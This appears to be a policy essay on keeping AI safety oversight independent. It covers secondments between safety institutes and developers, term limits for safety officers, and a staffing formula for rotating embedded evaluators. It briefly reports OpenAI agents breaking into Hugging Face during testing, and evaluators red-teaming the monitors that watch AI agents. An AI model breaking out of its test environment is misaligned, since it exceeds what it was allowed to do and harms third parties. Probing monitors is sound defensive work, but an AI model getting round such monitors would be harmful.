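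The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government has renegotiated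 them.

The American centre is much smaller than the British institute. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million this year, including part of a loan, and reports that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million. The American centre also has no permanent head, and the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June.

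Neither institute has announced that it has placed staff inside a developer, or that it wants to. An unannounced placement is possible, since *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a US process whose details are largely confidential. The nearest thing to a proposal came on 30 November, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered developers the institute's expertise to support independent evaluation of their models (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The institute could provide that expertise without seconding staff.

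### What a secondee would see that a tester does not

The institutes already receive models early and with safeguards off, so a secondee would add little by running the same tests at the developer. She would add knowledge of what happens before a model reaches the institute. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests, and an institute that examines finished models would not know about such an event unless the developer reported it.

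She could also bring better tests back to her institute. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a huge mistake along the way. Someone who had spent a year on a developer's monitoring team would have seen many such mistakes and know where to look for them.

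### When firms lend staff to public bodies

In most British precedents, staff move the other way, from firms to the public bodies that deal with them. The Takeover Panel, which regulates company takeovers, employs permanent staff alongside secondees from law firms, accountancy firms and investment banks, and its director general has often been a seconded banker. The Panel gets people with knowledge of current practice whom it could hardly afford to hire, and the firms get back someone who understands the rules.

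Secondees at the Takeover Panel work under checks that an AI developer's safety team lacks. A bid usually has at least two sides with good lawyers, so a ruling that is lenient to one will annoy the other, and either can ask the Panel's Hearings Committee to review it. The banks that second staff to the Panel also advise bidders in one deal and targets in the next, so they have no steady interest in lax rules. When a safety team at an AI developer decides that a result is harmless, nobody at the developer has the role of opposing that decision.

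In *Tax avoidance: the role of large accountancy firms* (2013), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the Big Four for lending staff to help the Treasury develop tax law and then advising clients on how to use it to pay less tax. KPMG had highlighted its staff's role in new tax rules when marketing its services. The firms replied that their secondees gave technical advice and did not make policy. The committee's evidence showed that secondees took knowledge back to their firms, but not that their advice to the Treasury had been biased, which would be much harder to establish.

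Accountancy firms, unlike the Panel's banks, nearly always act for taxpayers, so their interest in the rules is constant. A developer that lent an engineer to the British institute would be in much the same position, because the engineer would learn how the institute's tests work and then return to a company whose models must undergo them.

When an institute lends staff to a developer, this objection becomes the main benefit for the institute, which wants its secondee to return knowing the developer's weak points. Developers will see this as a drawback, because the institutes test models from several competing companies and a secondee from either institute would work for a government that may want the technology for its own purposes.

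### Whether a return date keeps a secondee independent

The usual argument for secondment is that someone who expects to return to her institute has little need of the developer's approval. That is true, but the argument also assumes that the institute wants her to be tough. De Zoete wrote in September that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An institute that needs a developer's goodwill to see any models at all may prefer a secondee who keeps relations friendly, and she could then go easy on the developer to please her own employer.

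The developer can also offer the seconded employee a job. The institute pays less than private companies, so a year-long secondment could become a job interview. Patent examiners granted more applications from law firms that later hired them, even though the patent office controlled their pay and promotion. A fixed return date does not reduce this incentive.

Even a one-year secondment may be long enough for familiarity to develop. FDA investigators' verdicts became less informative by their second visit to a plant, and a secondee works with her hosts every day. Knowing when she will leave may also affect when she reports problems. Argentine loan officers held back bad news until a handover was near, and a secondee could similarly hold back an awkward finding until she returns to her institute. That would be safer for her, but it may be too late if the developer has already released the model.

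Critics add that secondees absorb the host's outlook and carry it home. The best evidence on this concerns national civil servants on loan to the European Commission. Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol (2008), in *The Compound Machinery of Government*, surveyed and interviewed current and former secondees. While in Brussels, the officials acted largely as members of their department and as experts in their field, and to some extent took on the Commission's own perspective. The effect mostly did not last after they left. This supports the claim that secondees absorb the host's outlook but counts against the claim that they carry it home. However, people are poor judges of their own assumptions, and these officials did not return to jobs inspecting the Commission.

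Embedded war reporters are another useful comparison because, like secondees, they were paid by their home employers and posted temporarily. Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2004), in *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units*, found that embedded reporters' coverage of the invasion of Iraq was more favourable to the military than that of other reporters. Some of the gap may come from what embedded reporters were able to see rather than from sympathy with the soldiers. No comparable study has measured how a secondment affects safety judgments.

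An institute could run one cheaply. Before and after the loan, the secondee would rate the seriousness of incidents from several developers, with the names removed where possible. Suppose, with invented numbers on a ten-point scale, that her average rating falls from 6.0 to 5.0 for the host's incidents and from 6.0 to 5.8 for everyone else's. The change specific to the host is

(5.0 − 6.0) − (5.8 − 6.0) = −0.8

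If a secondee becomes more lenient towards the host in particular, the cause could be familiarity, or she may now know why some of the host's incidents were harmless. To tell which, the institute would also need to ask a colleague who had read the same technical evidence, but never worked there, to judge the same incidents.

### What an agreement would have to settle

| Term | Choice that protects her independence | Choice that teaches her more or makes the developer likelier to agree |
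|---|---|---|
| Employer | The institute pays all her salary, so the developer has no hold over it | The developer refunds her salary, so a poorly funded institute can afford the loan |
| Reporting line | The institute sets her tasks and reviews her work | The developer sets her tasks, so she takes part in real decisions |
| Publication | The institute publishes her findings, minus agreed kinds of secret, so that outsiders can judge them | She briefs the institute privately, so the developer's staff speak more freely around her |
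| Confidentiality | She can show evidence to named colleagues, who can question her conclusions | She shares only signs of serious danger, so the developer risks fewer secrets |
| Length | Six to twelve months, which leaves less time for friendships and for approvals she would have to defend | Two years, because she may need months to learn the systems |
| Later employment | She must return, and wait before joining the developer | She is free to move, so that good people volunteer |

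The first decision should be who the secondee reports to, because that determines what the loan is for. If the institute sets her tasks, she is effectively an embedded evaluator, and there is a strong case for publishing her findings. If the developer sets them, the loan is training, and the institute should not present her work as its own assessment. The worst arrangement would be for her to work under the developer's managers while the developer cites her presence as evidence of government oversight, which would make the oversight look more independent without making it so.

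A secondee who returns from a training placement should stay off evaluations of her host for a while. The European evidence suggests that the host's influence fades, though it doesn't show how fast, and California's 12-month look-back rule for AI auditors is a reasonable model. The restriction is manageable because the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so she could still work on evaluations of the other four.

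The US Defense Department may lend civilian employees to private companies, but they must then serve in government for twice as long as the loan. Under a similar rule, an official seconded to an AI developer for a year would owe two years of government service afterwards. This would protect the institute's investment in her and make a job offer from the developer less valuable, though a developer willing to wait could still make one. The requirement may also deter the people with the best job prospects, as the laws on utility commissioners seem to have done.

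Whatever its other terms, the secondment agreement needs to let the secondee report a serious danger to the institute immediately, without asking the developer. Otherwise, a secondee who learns something alarming has to choose between breaking the agreement and keeping quiet until the secondment ends.

### Objections to officials inside private laboratories

Some people already object to government involvement that falls well short of secondment. When the White House considered giving agencies such as the National Security Agency first access to new models, the James Madison Institute, a think tank, described the plan as arguably more intrusive than an earlier one and, in practice, a government sign-off. The Substack writer carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, compares such plans with China's compulsory security assessments, but notes that China's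 system is closely tied to controlling information. Secondees have no power to stop a release, which answers part of the complaint, but the institute that employs them might act on what they report.

That worry is greater in the United States because the centre is moving closer to politicians. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, the Associated Press cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

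Anthropic would have particular reason for caution. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of the company. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, later imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. The company's engineers might well say less in front of a colleague paid by that department, and a secondee whom colleagues avoid would learn little.

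Critics of self-regulation have the opposite complaint, that a secondment would use scarce public expertise on a private system of oversight. Under the White House accord, companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they are complying, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). In the Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing is supposed to play alongside these measures. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with so few developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A centre with $10 million a year probably cannot both run those assessments and lend its experts to developers.

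The US government might also object to British officials working inside American companies. The White House objected to the institute testing finished models before US agencies had done so, and a secondee would see unfinished ones. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any arrangement is. Google DeepMind would be the easiest place for the institute to try a secondment, since its headquarters are in London and the two already have a research agreement. But its parent company is American, so Washington could still ask it to keep a British official away from its newest models.

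## Term limits for the people who make safety decisions at AI developers

Evaluators and secondees can advise on a model's risks, but someone at the developer decides whether to accept those risks. The developer could limit how long that person serves. British companies already have rules for long-serving insiders, but these mostly lead to questions about the insiders' independence rather than their removal.

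### Seven years for auditors and nine for directors

An internal auditor checks the controls of the company that employs her, so her position is closer to a safety officer's than an outside auditor's is. According to PwC's *The Internal Audit Code of Practice*, under the British code for the profession, once a chief internal auditor has served more than seven years, the company should assess her independence and objectivity every year. She can stay if the assessment goes well. To protect her independence from the start, the board's audit committee appoints and removes her. She reports mainly to the committee's chair and normally has a secondary reporting line to the chief executive.

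The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, which applies to listed companies, treats more than nine years on a board as a reason to doubt the independence of a non-executive director, one who does not help run the company. The board may still call the director independent if it explains why. The code sets something close to a term limit only for the chair, whom it expects to leave after nine years on the board, with a short extension if the company needs time to find a successor. Companies may depart from the code, but they must disclose this, give reasons and say when they will comply.

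Research on directors gives some support to a threshold of about nine years. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) found that company value and profits rose with the average tenure of outside directors up to a point and then fell. Companies choose how long most directors stay, which could distort the comparison, so Huang and Hilary also studied outside directors who died suddenly. Share prices tended to rise when a death moved the board's average tenure closer to the best level and to fall when a death moved it further away. *Board tenure and firm performance* (Livnat and colleagues, 2021) put the turning point at about nine years.

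Profits are a poor measure of leniency, however, and a study that measured leniency more directly found the opposite. In *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?* (2015), Dou, Sahgal and Zhang found that companies with more independent directors who had served at least 15 years paid their chief executives less, were more likely to replace those who performed badly, and were less likely to misreport earnings deliberately. Directors who last 15 years may be unusually good, but the result is still a reason to doubt that long service generally makes directors lenient.

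### Who has held the posts

Most safety decision roles at frontier AI developers date from 2023 or later. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company in September 2023 to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models. AI Productivity, a news site, reports that Jared Kaplan took over the post from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish when Anthropic revised the policy in 2024.

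Outsiders on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, must also approve some of its risk reports. One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, stepped down to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

At OpenAI, the head of preparedness runs the team that assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. The first, Aleksander Madry, moved to a job on AI reasoning in mid-2024, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). The Substack newsletter Obsolete reported that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post after about eight months to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI was advertising the job in December 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025), and then recruited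 Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro held the post for roughly five months. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says its leaders on cyber, biological and other risks all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

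Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes Heidecke's departure. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Its chair in 2025, Sandhini Agarwal, left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

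| Post | Holder | Start | End | Months | Next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish | Sept 2023, when the policy began | Oct 2024 | 13 | Stayed as chief technology officer | GovAI; AI Productivity |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan | Oct 2024 | No successor reported | 25 so far | – | AI Productivity |
| Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 | 7 | Executive at Anthropic | Anthropic; Constantin |
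| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Dec 2023 | July 2024 | 7 | AI reasoning at OpenAI | Obsolete; Infobae |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 | March 2025 | 8 | Healthcare AI at OpenAI | Obsolete |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Feb 2026 | July 2026 | 5 | Other work | The Decoder; Constantin |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | Late 2024 | July 2026 | About 20 | Left OpenAI | Stan |
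| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group chair | Sandhini Agarwal | Feb 2025 | Between Feb and July 2026 | 12–17 | Left OpenAI | Obsolete; Axios |
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee chair | Zico Kolter | Sept 2024 | No successor reported | 26 so far | – | Obsolete |

The table runs to the end of November 2026 and leaves out Jain, who had served less than five months by then. It also leaves out Google DeepMind and Meta, because groups make these decisions there. In 2025, Google DeepMind had an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, who co-founded the company in 2010, and a separate council on responsibility and safety. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) referred the decisions to unnamed senior staff.

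### Whether a limit would ever bind

Seven of the nine people in the table have left their posts, after a median of eight months. That figure understates typical tenure because it omits the two who have served longest and seem to be still in post. With their service so far included, the nine terms are 5, 7, 7, 8, 12, 13, 20, 25 and 26 months, a median of about a year. The median would be 13 months if Agarwal chaired the advisory group until she left the company. The sample is tiny and six of the nine are from OpenAI, where the press has followed departures closely, so other developers may be more stable.

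None of these people has come near the seven-year review for internal auditors, the nine-year test for directors or even the five-year limit for US audit partners, because the oldest posts are only three years old. Kaplan would reach five years in October 2029.

A limit on the number of decisions could take effect much sooner. In the April 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, so a Responsible Scaling Officer would approve a fifth report after 15 to 30 months. At OpenAI, David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. But Robinson resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, so working on many launches evidently did not reconcile him to OpenAI's practices.

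OpenAI has one term limit, and it is stricter than those in other fields. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the leadership of the Safety Advisory Group rotates every year, to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". OpenAI did not name the group's members in the framework it published that day, so outsiders cannot easily check that the rotation happens.

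### What short tenures lose

Lost knowledge looks like the more immediate problem at OpenAI. The company had no head of preparedness for about ten months between Candela and Scandinaro, while several teams shared the work. Heidecke and Agarwal left in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Robinson left by early October. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety work was so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Frequent leadership changes would make this problem worse.

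Releases are also speeding up. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a July memo to staff that the company was training models much faster and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A new officer therefore has less time to learn before making a first decision.

People who leave a post can stay at the company, where their successors can still ask them questions. McCandlish, Madry and Candela all stayed. Madry later left OpenAI, in May 2026, but came back in October to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had asked him to return.

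However, moves inside the company create a self-interest threat. At least four of the seven who left their posts later worked for the company whose models they had judged. A head of preparedness who delays a release may want a job a few months later on the team whose release was delayed. A term limit would increase this threat unless the developer promised its safety officers a suitable next post in advance.

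The British governance code, as reprinted in Euronext (2024), says that the board's minutes should record directors' unresolved concerns and that a non-executive director who resigns with such concerns should put them in writing for the chair to circulate. An AI developer could ask the same of every departing safety officer, including those who only change jobs within the company. With little effort, this would preserve some of what the officer knows and give the board and the successor a list of doubts to check. The officer might still leave out anything that could harm a future career.

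### Years together before the appointment

People who have held a safety role only briefly may have worked with their colleagues for much longer. Heidecke ran safety systems for less than two years but had joined OpenAI in 2021. Agarwal had been at OpenAI for five years when she became chair of the advisory group. Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020, before they founded the company. By late 2026, Kaplan had been Responsible Scaling Officer for about two years and a colleague of Amodei's for nearly seven.

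The governance code deals with this by also counting employment at the company in the past five years as a reason to doubt a director's independence. Heidecke, Agarwal and Kaplan would all have failed this test when they took up their roles. The test is more useful for outsiders such as Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and is expected to strengthen its safety committee's work. He left OpenAI's staff in 2021, so that job would stop counting against him in 2026, although he may still know many people there.

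A developer that wants to measure familiarity should therefore count the time since the officer first worked with the people whose decisions she reviews. A hard limit on that time would exclude most of the people who understand the company's models, many of whom helped build the company. It makes more sense to use the measure as a trigger for extra checks.

### Checks that leave the officer in place

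A yearly independence review is the mildest of these checks. At an AI developer it should start in an officer's first year, since few officers would reach a seventh. Anthropic already pays for a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy, but that review covers procedure, not whether the officer's judgments were sound. Anthropic also bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. That rule doesn't cover friends or former colleagues, and it could not apply to the officer, who is an employee.

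A useful review would test the officer's judgments directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside expert receives the evidence from 20 of the officer's past cases without her conclusions. The expert agrees with the officer on ten cases, is stricter on eight and is more lenient on two. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the expert would be stricter on at least eight of the ten only about 5.5% of the time (56 ÷ 1,024). The expert may just be strict, so he should also judge cases that a different officer decided. This review takes expert time and works only if the officer has kept the evidence.

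A second signatory from outside could stop a bad decision before it took effect. Anthropic already requires two signatures on a Risk Report, but they are those of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Trust receive the report after both have signed, and must approve it only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on comparing its models' risks with those of other developers' models. Requiring their approval for every report would add two to four approvals a year, which seems manageable, but it would not cover models released between reports.

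At OpenAI, the advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2025) told the organisers of that year's Paris summit on AI that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. This is a weaker check than requiring the committee to sign off on each release, because the release goes ahead if members are unsure or badly informed and do nothing.

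An outside signatory would still depend on what insiders told her, and she could become familiar with them. Cuéllar's move from the Trust to Anthropic's staff after seven months shows that she would also need a cooling-off period. Each signatory might check less carefully because the other had looked, much as the Indian loan officers did when the bank could not tell whom to blame.

The last option is a rotating challenger. For each release, the developer assigns a different person to argue against approval. The developer keeps the officer's knowledge, and the challenger has no earlier approvals to defend. Vetting meetings at bank regulators also bring several people's views together, but nobody there has the job of opposing the decision. Each challenger also learns how the decision works, so over a year or two the developer would gain several possible successors to the officer.

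People may not take assigned opposition very seriously, though. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups produced more original solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone played the part. Where possible, a developer should therefore choose someone who already has doubts about the release and let her put them to the board in writing. If she comes from inside the company, she will also need protection, because she must go back to working with the people she opposed.

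Outside evaluators would not have that problem. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI is already short enough to serve as a term limit, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" among the rules for its assessors. But an assessor who studies agreed claims about a few models can't challenge a release decision unless the developer shows her the evidence before deciding.

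## What rotation would cost a small pool of AI evaluators

Replacing an evaluator requires someone else who can do the same work, and few people can. Reuters reported that METR has six employees inside Anthropic. If OpenAI, Google and Meta each admitted a team of the same size, the four companies would need 24 evaluators at any one time. With one-year terms, each followed by a one-year wait, they would need 53.

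### How many evaluators there are

METR lists 25 technical staff and 7 operations staff on its website, besides its leaders and policy staff. The technical staff are the most likely to fill seats at developers, and the team at Anthropic is equivalent in size to nearly a quarter of them. Press figures for METR's total staff are broadly consistent with the website. An April 2026 New York Times profile, republished in The Indian Express as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, described METR as a 30-person non-profit. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites a later Business Insider count of about 35. In October, CNBC (2026) gave a figure of fewer than 50 full-time staff, taken from METR's website.

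Other organisations add fewer candidates than their growth suggests. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from 8 employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. But writing such tests is different from looking for dangerous behaviour inside a developer. Apollo has already committed six researchers to OpenAI. Accenture could probably recruit faster than any non-profit, though it has a joint business with Anthropic. Demand will also rise in 2028, when the annual audits that Illinois requires may draw on many of the same people.

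### Whether the shortage is of money or people

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. That October, donors also committed about $38 million to a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND (RAND (2024)). The $71 million METR announced in August 2026 is also a total of commitments, which donors may pay over several years, so it isn't comparable with one year's income.

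METR's vacancy for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year. At those rates, the salaries of 53 evaluators would total between $15 million and $27 million a year, so $71 million would cover them for roughly three to five years if METR spent it on nothing else.

Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers and that the problem was talent, not money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, is more positive, crediting "strong interest from candidates" for several excellent hires, some from top PhD programmes. METR wrote the report for its supporters, which may have encouraged it to emphasise good news, but both accounts could be true if many people apply and few are qualified. One research vacancy, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), was still open in June after three months. That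 is weak evidence of a shortage, since METR may use one advertisement to hire several people.

METR's salaries don't look like the obstacle. The $503,000 that the press quotes is the top of the range for evaluators, and a September vacancy in cyberforensics went up to $578,583, according to the security writer Ottenheimer (2026) in *METR DFIR Role*. In 2025, Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for a researcher on model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection (Observer's *Anthropic Is Hiring Researchers to Study A.I. Consciousness and Welfare* (2025)). Its engineers in London reportedly earned up to £340,000 (City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*). The Anthropic figures are more than a year old and neither is for an evaluator, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the claim in METR's *Careers* that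 base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies.

As a non-profit, METR has no shares to offer, and a general job notice from the organisation (2026) describes pay as competitive with local technology companies "excluding equity". Anthropic, by contrast, recently had a very successful stock market flotation, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review.

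AI models can't yet make up for the shortage of evaluators. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models can take over some of the engineering. METR's progress report says they complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when the result is easy to check. But evaluators also need strategic judgment and a sense of what an adversary might do, and the report says models perform much worse on tasks that require either.

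### The staffing formula

The number of people that a rotation rule requires is:

People needed = S(T + C) ÷ (T − H)

An evaluator serves for T months, then must wait C months before working at any developer. She spends the first H months of her term shadowing a predecessor who still holds the seat, so she fills it herself for T − H months of each (T + C)-month cycle. Filling S seats therefore takes S × (T + C) ÷ (T − H) people. With a one-year term, a one-year wait and a month of shadowing, she fills the seat for 11 months out of 24. Each seat then needs about 2.2 people, and 24 seats need 53 (52.4 rounded up).

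All the inputs are assumptions. The 24 seats are based on four developers each having a team the size of METR's team at Anthropic, and the one-year wait is taken from California's look-back rule for AI auditors. The last column of the table is based on a newcomer working at half her normal output for three months, a loss of a month and a half of work per term.

| Months served | Months barred from every developer | People needed for 24 seats | Output lost to learning |
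|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 53 | 12.5% |
| 24 | 12 | 38 | 6.25% |
| 36 | 12 | 33 | 4.2% |
| 60 | 60 | 49 | 2.5% |
| 12 | 0 | 27 | 12.5% |
| 24 | 0 | 26 | 6.25% |

Going from one-year to two-year terms reduces the number of people needed by 15, but a third year reduces it by only 5 more. The fourth row applies the US rule for lead audit partners, five years on and five years off. It would need almost as many people as one-year terms with a one-year wait, because the longer absence offsets the benefit of the longer term.

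METR could give waiting evaluators research that needs no confidential access, such as a new version of its time-horizon test, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. But METR says in a job advert that it needs to run many more evaluations than it has so far. Evaluators barred from working with developers could help only with models that are already public.

Without rotation, 53 evaluators could fill 53 seats, or about 13 at each developer instead of 6. Rotation on these terms is worthwhile only if familiarity would make a permanent team overlook or excuse more problems than the seven extra evaluators at each developer would report. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the number of embedded evaluators should grow as models become more capable. If each team doubled to 12, the one-year rule would need 105 people.

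The formula also assumes that any evaluator can fill any seat and that nobody leaves the profession. Neither assumption fully holds, so the true number is higher than the one in the table. The economist Tom Cunningham, for example, came to METR from OpenAI, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and a look-back rule would keep such a recruit away from his old employer for a year. People who leave the profession also need replacing.

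### How long a newcomer takes to become useful

The figure of three months at half output is a guess, and there seems to be no published measurement to replace it. METR's record suggests that a skilled person can do narrow work much sooner. METR's *Updates* describe a staff member who spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. However, both assignments had a clear target, and METR presumably chose people who already knew how to attack such systems.

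Broader judgments take longer. METR spent about three months on its first industry-wide risk assessment, which covered the models, monitoring and internal use of AI at four developers. An embedded evaluator judging whether a risk report is sound needs more of this knowledge than a tester looking for one weak point. If evaluators worked at half output for their first six months while they learned, they would lose 25% of their output over a one-year term and 12.5% over a two-year term.

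General skill at evaluating AI takes far longer to build than knowledge of one developer. METR asks for at least eight years' experience even from the engineer who runs its computing systems. Rotating experienced evaluators between developers would preserve that skill, as rotation does for the FDA's investigators.

The learning loss and the staffing figures overlap, because a newcomer's month of shadowing is also one of her three slow months. If that month is counted only once, a one-year term yields the equivalent of 10 months of full work. With a one-year wait between terms, covering 24 seats at full output would take 58 people on one-year terms or 40 on two-year terms.

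### A clock that counts decisions

Anthropic released five models in the 111 days from 9 June to 28 September 2026. Someone who judged every release would have reached her fifth approval in that time, whereas a US audit partner takes five years to reach a fifth. She would have been barely past the learning period.

How much this matters depends on what makes evaluators lenient. Habit should grow with the number of decisions, whereas liking people and adopting their assumptions probably depend more on time spent together. If leniency depends on the number of decisions, and if five is the right limit (which no study has shown even for auditors), the length of a term depends on what counts as a decision. The next table uses the same one-year wait and month of shadowing.

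| What counts as a decision | Time to the fifth | People needed for 24 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Each model release, at Anthropic's pace | About 4 months | 128 |
| Each METR publication about Anthropic's work | About 7 months | 76 |
| Each Risk Report, every three to six months | 15 to 30 months | 47 to 35 |
| Each annual audit | 60 months | 30 |

The second row comes from METR's publication list, which includes six publications about Anthropic from March to November 2026. Different people wrote them, so no single evaluator has built up approvals that fast. The third row is closest to how METR wants to work. METR argues in its progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than assessments of one model at release. Periodic assessments would also slow the rate at which evaluators build up approvals.

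A four-month term would be unworkable because it would need five times METR's technical staff, and each person would lose more than a third of their output to learning. It might also be unnecessary. Two models released three weeks apart may go through nearly the same tests, so approving the second is hardly a new commitment. Argentine loan officers were still informative after about a dozen monthly ratings, whereas FDA investigators were already less informative by their second visit, but neither result separates the effect of the number of decisions from that of the time that passed.

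A team could limit each person's approvals without replacing anyone by taking turns to lead reviews. If six evaluators took successive releases at Anthropic's recent pace, each would lead a review about every five and a half months and reach her fifth about 22 months after her first, within a two-year term. This would do little about shared assumptions, since all six would still work in the same office and probably discuss every case, but it would require no extra staff.

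### What would lower the cost

Letting evaluators move straight from one developer to another reduces the number of people needed the most. With one-year terms, 24 seats would need 27 people instead of 53. An evaluator rotating through four developers would also spend three years away from each before returning, or six years with two-year terms. Both absences are longer than the two years that seemed too short for Chinese audit partners.

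Developers' fear for their secrets is the main obstacle to rotation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by code name. An evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would still remember Anthropic's plans despite such limits, but a contract can forbid her to use them, and a short gap would make them less valuable. If the gap were three months and Anthropic kept up its recent pace, it would have released three or four newer models by the time she started at OpenAI. Filling 24 seats with that gap would take 33 people at one-year terms, or 29 at two-year terms.

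The developers would also have to trust METR's own security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, and said it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Ottenheimer adds that a public viewer for METR's test transcripts exposed unpublished evaluation data until an outsider reported the fault. A company deciding whether to accept an evaluator from a competitor would have reason to ask about both incidents, although neither involved an evaluator who changed developers.

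Evaluators can shadow their predecessors even under a ban on serving two developers at once, provided there are a few more evaluators than seats. A spare evaluator can finish at her old developer, start at the new one and shadow the person she replaces, who then becomes the spare. With one-year terms and a one-year wait, three months of shadowing instead of one would raise the number of people needed from 53 to 64. Written records could replace some of the shadowing.

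Staggered terms would spread out the disruption without changing the total. In a team of six on two-year terms, one person would be replaced every four months, and the other five could answer the newcomer's questions. Common tools would shorten the learning period. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large-scale evaluations, for anyone to use. If every developer used the same software, an evaluator moving between them would only have to learn what was different about each company.

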